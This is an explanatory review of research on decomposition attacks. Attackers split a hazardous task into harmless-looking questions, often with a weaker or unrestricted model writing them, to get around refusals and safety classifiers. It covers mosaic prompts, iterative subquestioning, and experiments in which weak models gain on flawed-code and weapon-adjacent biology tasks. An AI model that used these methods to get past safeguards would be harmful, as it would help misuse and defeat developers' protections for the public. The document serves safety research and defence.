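# Can attackers split up a hazardous task without already having the expertise?

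## What splitting a task means and what is disputed

Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller questions, getting an answer to each one separately, and combining the answers. People work this way all the time, but it becomes an AI safety concern when the parts look harmless and the whole task is one that developers train their models to refuse, such as helping to build a weapon or break into a computer network. Someone who would be refused help with the whole task may still get answers to the parts.

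Researchers disagree about who can split a hazardous task well. It may take the same expertise that refusals are meant to withhold, in which case the method mostly helps specialists. Or beginners may be able to do it, perhaps by having a weaker AI model split the task, which would mean refusals protect much less than they seem to.

In this research, the decomposer is the person or model that chooses the questions and combines the answers. A safeguarded model is a capable model that refuses requests it recognises as harmful. An unrestricted model does not refuse them, and is usually a weaker model whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can remove the safeguards from such open-weight models far more easily than from closed ones, and that a developer cannot recall the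 weights after release.

Papers use different names for the decomposer and the safeguarded model. *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, a Microsoft paper by Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), calls them the "orchestrator" and the "consultant", while other papers call the safeguarded model the "aligned" or "victim" model. In the Microsoft paper, the orchestrator is itself an AI model and works inside a harness, meaning the instructions, tools and memory that researchers put around a model so that it can work through a long task. The paper describes this arrangement as a separation of intent from expertise, in which the orchestrator holds the purpose and the consultant has technical knowledge but receives only fragments of the problem.

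### How safeguards judge a request

The oldest safeguard is refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to do it. The model learned to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe based on the intent its wording implied, and then to comply fully or refuse outright. This works when people reveal their intent, but it works badly on dual-use questions, which have both innocent and harmful uses, because their wording often doesn't show the intent. In one of the paper's examples, an older OpenAI model answered one version of a technical request and refused another that asked for the same information.

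Their alternative judges the answer instead of the question. During training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is *r = h × s*. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is. For a borderline question, the highest reward goes to a general answer that leaves out the operational detail, or to a refusal that points to something constructive. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of tests for this behaviour, has a similar target of full help for benign requests, limited help for dual-use ones and refusal for malicious ones.

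For a harmless question, though, safety in the formula is 1, so the reward equals *h* and training pushes the model towards the most helpful answer it can give. That is the right behaviour for nearly everyone who asks, but it is also what a decomposer wants.

Developers add filters on top of the training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models, called classifiers, that score both the user's input and the model's output for harm. The output classifier scores the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces the separate input and output filters with "exchange classifiers", which judge an answer together with the question that prompted it. Bengio and colleagues call this layering "defence-in-depth", and note that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by breaking a request into smaller steps.

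These safeguards mostly judge one message, or one exchange, at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally distinguishes "direct harm" from decomposition attacks. In direct harm, a single message realises a harmful intent by itself, so a monitor needs no context to catch it. In a decomposition attack, the harmful goal follows only from several messages taken together, so a filter that scores them one by one can't detect it, however accurate the filter is.

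A developer also cannot fix this by making the filter stricter. Students, hobbyists and working engineers ask the same harmless questions, and Russinovich and colleagues point out that tightening filters indiscriminately would block large classes of legitimate technical help.

### The five jobs of a decomposer

So a harmless-looking part can pass. It doesn't follow that a pile of answered parts amounts to a finished task. Palisade Research's *Decomposition*, a summary page from an AI safety group, divides the method into three stages: break the task down, send the subtasks to the model in separate interactions, and compose the answers. As a description of a computer program that is fine. For a person, it runs together several things that can go wrong for different reasons, and five jobs are easier to reason about:

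1. Knowing which subproblems exist. This takes an outline of the field: what the stages are, roughly in what order they come, and which depend on which.
2. Getting each subproblem answered. The answers consist mostly of specific facts, and the safeguarded model supplies them. The decomposer needs enough vocabulary to ask something precise.
3. Judging whether an answer is right. This takes either facts of one's own to check it against or some way of testing it, and reading the test may take practised skill.
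4. Integrating the answers. Integration means making the separate answers work together as one result, including finding and fixing errors. It draws on a much finer outline than the one that produced the questions, and on experience of how things fail.
5. Carrying out the result. If the result is a document, almost nothing remains to do. If it is a physical object, this is where practised skill counts most.

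Much of that practised skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. Bengio and colleagues use the term for the practical expertise that people usually build only through hands-on laboratory work. They add that AI systems can already provide some kinds of this expertise, for instance by helping to troubleshoot a procedure. It is an open question how much tacit knowledge people can learn through text, pictures and conversation.

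Integration is easy to overlook because a typical knowledge test for a model is a long list of unrelated questions, which doesn't measure it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a higher score on one such test, on chemistry, does not by itself show that the model can integrate its knowledge into a multistep task. Likewise, having correct answers to separate questions does not by itself show that a person can combine them to carry out a task.

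### A beginner builds a canoe

Suppose someone who has never worked with wood wants to build a canoe with a hull of overlapping planks and steam-bent ribs.

Knowing the subproblems is the easy part. Any book on wooden boatbuilding, for example, lists them: choose a design, draw it at full size, set up the moulds, cut the planks, bend the ribs, fasten everything, and seal the hull. A beginner can learn this outline in an evening without becoming an expert.

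Getting answers is easy too. A chatbot will explain in seconds which glue holds under water, which wood bends without breaking, and how long to steam a rib (a common rule of thumb is an hour for each inch of thickness). None of these questions gives it a reason to refuse.

Then the beginner steams the first rib for the recommended time, bends it, and it cracks. The recommended time was only an average. An experienced builder flexes the wood a little to feel whether it is ready, and puts it back in the steam if it isn't. The beginner can't feel this, and can't easily tell what went wrong. The wood may have been too dry, the grain may have run the wrong way, the steam may have been too cool, or the rib may have sat on the bench too long before bending. The beginner could reasonably ask about any of these next, but choosing among them is the hard part.

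Integration errors are harder to notice. Suppose a beginner asks an adviser which wood bends best, and the adviser recommends freshly cut, damp wood. In a separate conversation, the beginner asks for a strong waterproof glue, and the adviser recommends one that needs dry wood. Both answers are correct, but following both produces a joint that fails. A builder would know to let the bent ribs dry before gluing them. Because the beginner split the questions, the adviser never had the information in either conversation that would have prompted this warning.

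The last part is the woodwork itself. The edges of the planks have to meet closely along the whole hull, but a poor joint can look much like a good one in the workshop. The beginner finds out that a joint is poor when the boat is on the water and leaks.

Many beginners do finish a canoe. They break some of its ribs, ask around, and try again, and by the end they have become somewhat skilled. They need time, material to waste, and mistakes that show up soon enough to learn from. These conditions vary widely between fields. A faulty computer program often fails within seconds and prints an error message, which helps the beginner judge what went wrong. A leak in a canoe appears after weeks of work and gives few clues about its cause.

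### The expertise objection and the reply

The expertise objection is the claim that only someone who already has the protected knowledge can decompose the task well. If so, decomposition helps only those who need it least. Whoever splits the task has to know what is missing to ask for it, and has to notice when an answer is wrong to use it safely. The safeguarded model receives only fragments, so it can't point out that two of them conflict, and whoever splits the task has to catch all the errors.

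*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the subject, argues that users can assemble forbidden outputs from permitted ones, an attack it calls "mosaic prompts". It assumes a knowledgeable attacker who understands how the pieces fit together.

The reply is that this structure is easy to get. Glukhov and colleagues themselves allow that a user might learn it from the model. Reworr, in *Decomposition as a Long-Term LLM Safety Flaw*, an unfinished draft from Palisade Research, concedes that splitting a task takes some knowledge of the field, but argues that a general understanding is usually enough and is typically legitimate and harmless. A model can also do the splitting. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a weaker model write the questions, and other researchers have since run similar experiments.

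The objection and the reply are partly about different skills. The reply is most convincing about knowing which subproblems exist, since the canoe book lists them. The objection is most convincing about judging the answers, integrating them and carrying out the task. A beginner could use an overview to write the right questions and still be unable to spot a bad answer, so evidence about one skill does not settle the dispute about the other.

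One could extend the reply by saying that a beginner can also ask for help with judging. The beginner with the cracked rib, for example, can describe the crack and get a list of likely causes. This seems right, but it helps only after the beginner has noticed a problem, and the dangerous errors are the ones that look fine at the time, like the joint that seems tight on land. The beginner also has to recognize which details to report. More formal arguments about whether anyone can split a task properly without already knowing its answer depend on much the same point.

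The two sides also need to agree on how to measure whether something "helps". The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better someone does with a given source of help than with the next best source. For the canoe builder, the next best source is the book, so a chatbot that merely repeats the book provides no uplift even if the canoe floats. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares how people perform with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone. Russinovich and colleagues apply the idea to models, and say there is uplift when consulting the safeguarded model lets the orchestrator finish a task that it cannot finish alone in the same harness.

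How much splitting a task helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could do without it. Jones and colleagues observe that an attacker who can already produce the harmful output gains nothing in particular from combining models, so the method matters only for attackers with some limit on what they can do. This partly supports the expertise objection, but an expert who could do every part unaided may still save months. Bengio and colleagues describe it as unresolved whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make people with existing expertise more efficient or enable novices with little prior knowledge. A novice is broadly a person without training in the field concerned, but researchers draw that line in different places. A biology graduate who has never handled a virus is a very different novice from someone who last studied biology at school.

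The dispute matters to developers because it affects how much protection refusals provide. Refusals can't stop a specialist who can read the literature, so their main value is in holding back everyone else. *Constitutional Classifiers* likewise says attacks on safeguards are concerning because they could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes that would otherwise be beyond them. If the expertise objection is correct and splitting a task takes expertise, refusals keep most of that value, and a developer could reasonably tolerate experts getting around them.

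If beginners can split up a hazardous task without expertise, a developer who judges questions one at a time is not holding them back either. Defences would have to follow whole sequences of questions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) describes some early work in that direction. This would mean retaining and examining far more of what innocent users ask, and an attacker who spread the questions over several companies' models would still leave each company with only part of the sequence. The answer could also differ between fields. Refusals might still hold back beginners whose task takes hands-on skill, but do little to stop those who need only working code.

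## Arguments over whether splitting a task requires knowing the answer

The expertise objection is about as old as research on the attack. When Glukhov and colleagues introduced mosaic prompts in 2023, they described a forbidden text *w* with a short formula:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

Each *e* is a piece that the model will produce on request, and *S*, the structure, is everything the user needs to know about how the pieces fit together. Only the pieces pass through a filter, and *S* stays with the user.

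The paper mentions in a footnote that the idea has a precedent in fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots must never harm a human being, but Asimov found a loophole in his own rule. Several robots can together poison someone if each does something that looks innocent to it, although whoever gives the orders has to know what the combined result will be.

The same goes for *S*, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that many users won't know it. They give the example of a model that is allowed to output letters of the alphabet. A user could assemble any forbidden text from single letters, but would have to know which letter comes next and so already have the text, which means that all the knowledge is in *S* and none comes from the model.

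At the other extreme, the user asks for everything in one request. Then *S* is trivial and the user needs to know almost nothing, but the model refuses. Real attempts fall between these extremes. Smaller pieces look more innocent but take more knowledge to assemble. This trade-off is probably the best general argument for the expertise objection, because each refusal pushes the user towards smaller pieces. We can't tell from it how quickly the required knowledge grows, though, and the 2023 paper concludes that the practical risk needs assessing case by case.

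### The objection in three premises

Written out in full, the objection goes like this:

1. Choosing the right questions takes advance knowledge of how the task breaks down.
2. Using the answers takes the ability to spot the wrong ones and make the rest work together.
3. Nobody has that knowledge and that ability without already having the knowledge that refusals protect.

So only someone who already has the protected knowledge can decompose the task well.

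The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which of the three premises is false. Plato's *Meno* contains much the same puzzle. Meno asks how you can search for something if you don't know what it is, and how you would recognise it if you found it. The usual answer is that people know a little about what they are looking for, which is often enough to start with. Most replies to the expertise objection take the same form.

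One online critic of an early study argued bluntly for the second premise. Participants in the study had tried to get a plan for obtaining a dangerous virus from Llama-2, an open-weight Meta model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The researchers reported that the model could guide a user quickly if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. The critic replied that only someone who was already an expert could do that. When participants got stuck, the researchers also questioned the model themselves to find out whether it could supply the missing information, and unlike the participants, they knew what to ask for.

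Nobody in that study needed to hide anything from the model, so it didn't test decomposition. But someone who splits up a task has the same trouble with wrong answers, and has it for every piece. One of the researchers replied that they were mainly worried about later, more reliable models. Models have improved a great deal since Llama-2, which leaves the user fewer errors to catch, but the improvement doesn't give a beginner a better way to catch the ones that remain.

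### Knowing what to ask

Exact settings and common mistakes tend to be in specialist papers or in people's heads, but the outline of a field is usually public, as it was for the canoe. So premise 3 is weak when applied to the outline.

Reworr relies on this point in arguing that a general understanding is normally enough. The draft supports the argument with one example, a simple piece of malicious software whose main components are common knowledge. That is a favourable case, and generalising from it to a long laboratory process would be rash. Reworr also lists as a limitation that a weaker decomposer may split a task less effectively, or in a way that is easier to detect. Someone with only a rough outline of a task may therefore split it poorly.

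How much of a task's outline a beginner already knows also depends on how "beginner" is defined. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate. It defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Someone who has read about a subject for two weeks usually can't do the work but tends to know the main stages. The safety case also uses a "time-cost curve", which relates the time a novice spends to the probability of success. This seems a better way to think about decomposition than asking whether a novice "can" do it, because help with the outline might save two weeks of reading but still leave a year of practical work.

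Splitting a task may also be partly a general skill that depends little on any one field. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the attack's success depends on the quality of the questions, including how finely they divide the task and how fully they cover it. The researchers trained a weaker model on 700 examples of a stronger model splitting up harmless exam questions, and the weaker model then did better at splitting harmful tasks. In further tests, they traced the gain to better splitting and ruled out a broader increase in the model's ability.

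The training material contained nothing hazardous, so at least part of the skill of splitting tasks well can be learned without protected knowledge. But a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about most fields, and this further training may only have taught it to use what it knew about how they are organised. A person wouldn't learn how an unfamiliar field is organised by practising on 700 exam questions.

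Premise 1 also assumes that the attacker must personally know the task's structure. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a software tool connected to a model might combine the pieces even when the user couldn't. Someone would still have to build the tool, and that person may well be an expert, but one expert could equip many beginners. The objection would then apply only to the first person to decompose a task.

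### Learning what to ask along the way

Contrary to Premise 1, an attacker can gain the knowledge while splitting up the task. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works in rounds. The attacker's model starts with the forbidden question and writes a small batch of narrower ones. It sends each of these to the safeguarded model and adds whatever is relevant in the answer to its notes, which it reads before writing the next batch. After *k* rounds of *m* questions each, or *km* in total, it uses the notes to answer the original question.

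The canoe builder could work this way. The builder asks about curved ribs and learns that other builders steam "green" wood. Having never heard of green wood, the builder asks what it is and learns that it is freshly cut and still damp. The builder didn't need to know the term at the start, because the first answer supplied it in time for the next question.

This is a good reply to premise 1, and it probably explains why attackers with fairly general knowledge can make a lot of progress. But it works only for gaps that an answer mentions. Neither answer contained an unfamiliar word or any other reason to ask a further question, so more rounds wouldn't reliably reveal the conflict between the damp wood and the glue.

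*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* provides some evidence that splitting a task gives worse results than asking the original question directly, based on cases where the stronger model would answer it. Attackers accept the worse results when the model refuses the original question.

### Checking an answer you couldn't have produced

Premise 2 looks right, since somebody has to catch the errors. The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is the weak point, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have come up with. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Filling in the grid takes a long time, but anyone can check a completed one. Similarly, a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a large website, but an ordinary visitor can tell within minutes whether it works.

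Programming is the most important case. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) observes that a person can check a piece of code by compiling and running it, and that models can write many of the tests for larger systems.

Checking an answer tends to be easier than finding one in other areas as well. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared how many times models had to use search tools to find an answer and to verify one. Verifying took fewer uses on most of the tasks, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder.

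In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then marked their own work step by step. Human annotators decided which steps were correct. On all but a few problems, each model marked steps correctly more often than it wrote correct steps. *Hard2Verify* presents this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

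That result is weaker than it sounds. If 70% of a model's steps are correct, a checker that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators 70% of the time, so its marking rate would equal the solve rate. Beating the solve rate shows only that a checker does better than blanket approval. The checkers were also the models that had written the solutions, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether someone much weaker could do the checking.

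Finding an easy check can itself take expertise. The paper on deep search gives the multiplication of large matrices, which are grids of numbers, as an example of a task where checking takes about as much work as solving. But a well-known shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, makes checking much faster. To check whether *A* × *B* = *C*, you pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. This takes far less work than multiplying the grids, and a few repetitions make it very unlikely that an error goes unnoticed. Someone who had never heard of the shortcut would have to redo the whole multiplication. So it isn't enough for premise 3 to be false in principle, because the beginner also has to know about the quick test or be able to find it.

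The decomposer can have a model do some of the checking. The safeguarded model can check answers one at a time, but if it sees the assembled result, the purpose becomes visible and it may refuse. An unrestricted model can check the whole result, but it is usually weaker. In experiments by Russinovich and colleagues, the weaker model had to validate and combine the returned pieces itself, and they conclude that consulting the stronger model amplifies the weaker model's ability without replacing it. If weak checkers can reliably judge strong work, as the optimistic reading of *Hard2Verify* suggests, premise 3 is seriously weakened.

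### Slow, costly and ambiguous tests

Wei lists five conditions that make checking easy: there is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, one can check many candidates at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and it shows which of several attempts is better. A short computer program often meets most of them. Laboratory work often fails several at once, and then the argument from easy checking no longer applies. Wei also notes that some tasks take much longer to check than to do. A scientist can propose a hypothesis in a moment but may need years to test it.

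Slow testing alone makes a large difference. Suppose a decomposer has ten plausible answers to a question, only one is right, and the only way to find it is to try them in random order. This takes between five and six tries on average, or about a minute if each try takes ten seconds. If each takes three weeks, the search takes nearly four months, and each failure also uses up materials. An expert who could rule out eight of the ten answers by looking at them would save most of that time.

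Integration is also harder when the parts can't be tested separately. Opening a lock with four dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, takes at most 40 tries if each dial clicks at the right number, but up to 10,000 if nothing happens until all four are right. A programmer can usually run one part of a program before writing the next, which is like having the lock that clicks. In some physical processes, the only test comes at the end, and a failure could come from any stage or from a conflict between two of them.

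Ambiguous tests are a separate problem, because most of the answers that pass can be wrong. Suppose one in ten candidate answers is right and a test is correct 80% of the time. Out of 100 candidates, 8 of the 10 right ones and 18 of the 90 wrong ones pass, so fewer than a third of those that pass are right. A trained scientist repeats the test and compares the results with those from samples whose behaviour is already known. A beginner may trust the first passing result, and the skill needed to avoid that mistake is often partly tacit.

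Automation doesn't yet solve the problem for claims about the physical world. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes how a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, gives a verdict that persuasion can't change. But someone must first translate the claim into formal logic, which the paper describes as an unsolved problem for empirical claims, such as the claim that a particular drug target is promising.

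The division between software and laboratories has exceptions. A program can run without reporting an error and still do the wrong thing, and confirming one reported flaw in a large system is much easier than confirming that the system has none. Some laboratory tests give a clear answer within a day. But the objection depends on the quality of feedback, which is generally better in software. Premise 3 is therefore most doubtful for hacking and most plausible for long physical processes whose errors appear late.

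### Why the adversary has to be bounded

Jones and colleagues formally define misuse from the attacker's side. At each turn, an adversary picks a model from a set and a prompt to give it, based on everything that has happened so far, and receives an output *o*. A test *r* gives 1 if the output is the harmful thing the adversary wanted, and 0 otherwise. The adversary wins if it gets an output with *r*(*o*) = 1 within *N* turns, and loses otherwise.

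The definition only works if the adversary's abilities are limited. Someone who can already write the harmful output could paste it into a prompt and tell a model to copy it. This would technically count as a success, even though the adversary gained nothing. The trick works as well with one safe model as with several, so a study that allowed it couldn't show that combining models was dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be "bounded", meaning that there is something it can't do alone.

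They describe two natural settings in which this holds. In one, the misuse has to be automated, so a human chooses one strategy in advance and can't step in to fix individual cases. In the other, the models are superhuman and no person could produce the output unaided. They mostly study the automated setting.

Automation is consistent with the expertise objection. The person who chooses the fixed strategy might be a specialist who could do any single case by hand but lacks the time to do thousands. In the superhuman setting, everyone has limited ability, including experts. Neither case quite matches that of a beginner attempting something that trained people already know how to do. Jones and colleagues extend their conclusion to people in general, arguing that human adversaries also have fixed strength. But people learn, and someone who has been asking questions for two months is less limited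 than they were on the first day.

Their definition also gives the adversary the test *r*, so the adversary can check at every turn whether it has won. This is a fair assumption for a script that either runs or doesn't, but for a physical process it takes for granted the hardest part of premise 2. The bounded adversary is useful for ruling out a trivial kind of success, but it doesn't show whether a beginner would recognise a real one.

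### Measuring what the attacker learns

A bound on ability still allows only two categories, "able" and "unable". Glukhov and colleagues (2024) use degrees of belief instead. They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to force a particular forbidden output from the model, and either gets it or doesn't. An "inferential adversary" starts with some prior belief about the answer to a forbidden question, asks permitted questions, and becomes more confident as the answers come in, though the model may never produce anything forbidden.

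They measure the attacker's gain with a quantity called impermissible information leakage:

leakage = *p*_after × log(*p*_after / *p*_before)

Here *p*_before is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before asking anything, and *p*_after is the probability afterwards. The logarithm measures the proportional growth in this probability. It is the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold, even though the second attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by *p*_after corrects for this, giving scores of about 1.98 for the first rise and 0.02 for the second with natural logarithms.

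Suppose a question has four possible answers. A novice starts by guessing, with a 0.25 probability of being right, and finishes at 0.60. The leakage is 0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.25), or about 0.53. An expert starts at 0.55 and also finishes at 0.60, so the leakage is 0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.55), or about 0.05. The novice gained about ten times as much from the model as the expert did, which, taken at face value, is the opposite of what the expertise objection implies.

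But the example assumes that both people end up at 0.60. This requires the novice to ask the right questions and use the answers, and whether a novice can do that is the point in dispute. If the novice instead asks poorer questions and gets only from 0.25 to 0.35, while the expert asks better ones and gets from 0.55 to 0.95, the same formula reverses the ranking, with the novice's leakage falling to about 0.12 and the expert's rising to about 0.52. The formula can score a gain once someone has measured the two beliefs, but it can't predict who will make the gain.

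Leakage is also a poor guide to how often an attacker is misled. A novice who starts at 0.25 and becomes certain of a wrong answer has a *p*_after of 0 and a leakage of 0, the same leakage as someone who learned nothing. Glukhov and colleagues intend something like this, since an attacker who is confident in a wrong answer is acceptable to the developer. But anyone asking whether a beginner could finish a long task needs to know about confident mistakes, because one may ruin every later stage.

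The same framework does explain why harmless answers can be revealing in combination. Suppose a key is either red or blue, and an attacker thinks the two equally likely. The attacker learns from one answer that the key is the same colour as the door, and from another that the door is red. Neither fact alone changes the attacker's belief about the key. Together they raise the probability that it is red from 0.5 to 1, which is a leakage of ln 2, or about 0.69. The 2024 paper's limit on the total leakage from *k* answers is therefore *k* times the limit for a single answer, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. In this example, the second term accounts for all of the leakage. The mathematics assumes that the attacker will put the two facts together. Anyone can do that with a key and a door, but in an unfamiliar field it may take an expert to notice that two facts are related.

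Glukhov and colleagues also show what a developer would have to give up to guarantee protection against such attackers. One defence they analyse gives the real answer only some of the time, and otherwise returns something useless, such as a blank. To set the probability of giving the real answer, the developer divides the most leakage it will tolerate from one answer by the largest leakage that the answer could give any attacker it is worried about, and caps the result at 1.

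Suppose a single answer would produce the original gains of 0.53 for the novice and 0.05 for the expert, and the developer will tolerate a gain of 0.10. If the developer is guarding against novices as well as experts, the model can answer only about 19% of the time, and it must refuse honest users who ask the same thing as often as it refuses attackers. If the developer accepts the expertise objection and guards only against experts, the model can answer every time, because the expert's gain of 0.05 is already under the limit.

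## Experiments in which a weaker model writes the questions

How well a beginner would split up a task is an empirical question, so several groups of researchers have run experiments in which a weak model takes the beginner's place. The weak model splits up the task, and the researchers measure how much its score improves when it can consult a safeguarded model.

A large improvement is evidence against the objection that attackers need expertise to split up a task, at least for that model and that task. Whether the result also applies to people depends on what the weak model already knew and what the researchers gave it.

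### A split that people designed

Jones and colleagues ran some of the earliest of these experiments in 2024. They used Claude 3 and Llama 2 models, which are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The design is still useful because they tested their own way of splitting up a task separately from splits that a model came up with.

The gains were largest when the researchers split the task themselves. The goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might try to slip into a public software project. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable Claude 3 model, wrote 100 programming exercises and described three possible flaws for each, making 300 tasks. In every task, a Claude 3 model wrote a safe version of the program, and then a weaker model edited it to add the flaw.

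Llama 2 70B succeeded on 43% of the tasks when it edited Opus's programs and on 2% when it had to write the flawed program in one go. When used alone, Opus refused every time.

Working in steps can help a model even without help from another model, so the researchers added a baseline in which one model does every part. Llama 2 70B wrote its own safe program, edited it, and succeeded on 3.3% of the tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from Opus. The baseline also weakens the explanation that splitting the task just made Llama less likely to refuse. Llama refused 46% of the direct requests but only 3% of the requests to edit its own program, and it still nearly always failed.

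Other weak models gained less. Mistral 7B rose from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. The smaller Llama 2 models did badly, and the 13B model did worse than the 7B, reaching only 4% while the 7B reached up to 11%. Jones and colleagues offer refusals as an explanation, since the 13B model still refused about 84% of the time. Their figures fit this explanation, because when only the attempts with Opus that produced a program are counted, the success rates work out at about 18% for the 7B model, 25% for the 13B and 43% for the 70B. A better test would have removed the weak models' refusals first, as a real attacker could.

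The researchers came up with the two steps, and each task named and explained the flaw, so none of these weak models had to work out how to split a task. The experiment does show that a very simple split can work. Anyone who knew the two steps could have applied them to all 300 tasks without understanding the programs.

### Letting the weak model choose

In another experiment, the weak model did the splitting. Claude 3 Opus wrote 130 tasks that each called for a hacking script. For each one, the weak model wrote three harmless tasks that resembled it, and a Claude 3 model solved them. The weak model was then given the solutions and attempted the original task.

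With help from Opus, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% to 22% (from 14 tasks to 28). When Mixtral solved the three harmless tasks itself, its success rate was only 8.5%, so the improvement came from Opus's solutions. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 2% to 5%, a difference of four tasks.

This is a loose kind of decomposition. The three harmless tasks were more like worked examples. They weren't parts of the original task, and their solutions didn't have to fit together. Mixtral needed some idea of what a similar program would look like, but not a list of everything the harmful one required. People often learn to program this way too, by adapting the solution to a related problem.

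The single-model baseline mattered more in a third experiment. Mistral 7B had to write tweets that would make a particular Twitter user think worse of a politician, with GPT-4 playing the user. It succeeded 47% of the time when asked directly, 68% when it split the task and did every part itself, and 72% when Opus solved the parts. Without the middle figure, the whole gain would appear to come from Opus. When the tweets had to work on two users at once, the three figures were 18%, 25% and 34%, so Opus contributed more to the harder task.

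GPT-4 also graded the programs and scripts by reading them. Jones and colleagues say that having experts grade all 12,000 outputs for the flawed-program task would have cost too much, and admit that some of the authors struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They argue that a poor grader would probably make the same mistakes when grading the output of single models as when grading the output of combinations.

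This seems reasonable for the hacking scripts, because Mixtral wrote the final version either way. It is less convincing for the flawed programs, because the combined method had Llama edit code written by Claude Opus, and a grader that only reads a program could easily prefer the tidier one. The researchers graded one set of results by hand, in an experiment with image generators, without knowing which method had produced each image. The combination of models did better there too.

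### Small models and technical questions

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues used a test that was easier to grade: multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public collection covering knowledge close to what weapons and cyberattacks require. They kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, acted as decomposers, writing subquestions for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which was protected by the filter. In each attack, the decomposer wrote three subquestions, read the answers, and wrote three more.

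The researchers compared splitting with PAIR, a jailbreak in which an attacking model keeps rewording a request that the target model would normally refuse until the target model answers. They scored both methods by leakage, which measures how much more probability the attacker gives to the correct answer afterwards. Mistral's average leakage from split questions was 0.95 in biology and 0.48 in chemistry, against 0.43 and 0.32 with the jailbreak. Llama's was 0.59 and 0.38, against 0.28 and 0.16. Splitting produced more leakage in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance.

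These averages are hard to interpret in practical terms. If a decomposer started every question with a 0.25 probability of the correct answer, equal to guessing among four options, a leakage of 0.95 would mean finishing at about 0.81 (with natural logarithms). But decomposers start some questions much lower, and a few of these can pull up the average. A rise from 0.02 to 0.90, for example, gives a leakage of 3.4. Mistral's higher score also doesn't mean that it asked better questions than Llama, because it may have started with lower probabilities and had more to gain.

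Llama 3.1 8B has safeguards but still wrote useful questions, so an attacker may not always need an unrestricted model to split up a task. But neither model worked out how to split questions on its own. The researchers showed them worked examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable model, wrote some of these to suit technical questions.

The filter in the 2024 experiment blocked the selected questions, but an attacker with access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had little reason to split them up. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* reports that both models answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions when asked directly.

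### Fifty questions that strong models refuse

The same researchers therefore made a harder test by having GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP biology questions to be more dangerous and more difficult. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four out of five tries. Of 7,500 candidates, 57 passed, and the researchers dropped the seven most similar to the others, leaving 50.

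The decomposer was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba that scored near chance on these questions on its own. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when the researchers asked it the questions directly. When Qwen split the questions, put the parts to GPT-5 and chose the final answers, the score was 45.3%. After the researchers trained Qwen to split questions, the score was 50.6%.

The jump from 1.3% to 45.3% overstates how well the method worked. GPT-5 scored far below chance because it refused, so guessing would have scored higher. Qwen alone is the better baseline, and assuming four options per question, the gain over it is about 20 percentage points. Qwen would score 45.3% if it knew 27% of the answers and guessed the rest, and 50.6% if it knew 34%.

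Qwen's low starting score is also partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the weak models used in the difficulty check, so the test leaves out biology that it knew. A model guessing at random has about a 63% chance of getting a question wrong in at least four of five attempts, so the check keeps most of the questions on which a model is guessing and removes nearly all those it can answer reliably. Qwen scored near chance on these 50 questions, but it may know a fair amount about the same subjects.

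The answer key has a similar weakness. An answer counts as correct if strong models agreed on it, so a mistake they share would be scored as correct. Still, the questions seem to measure real knowledge of biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a 0.94 correlation with ability on other biology tests, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP biology questions.

Decomposition helped less on hacking questions. The researchers made only 15 of them, and models refused fewer of these to begin with, so decomposition had less room to help.

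### Training a decomposer on harmless questions

The weaker model, Qwen, learned to split dangerous questions by training on 700 harmless exam questions, including a reading-comprehension question about school life in Australia. OpenAI's o3-mini had already split each of these into 3 to 12 parts. The training took 40 minutes on eight high-end processors.

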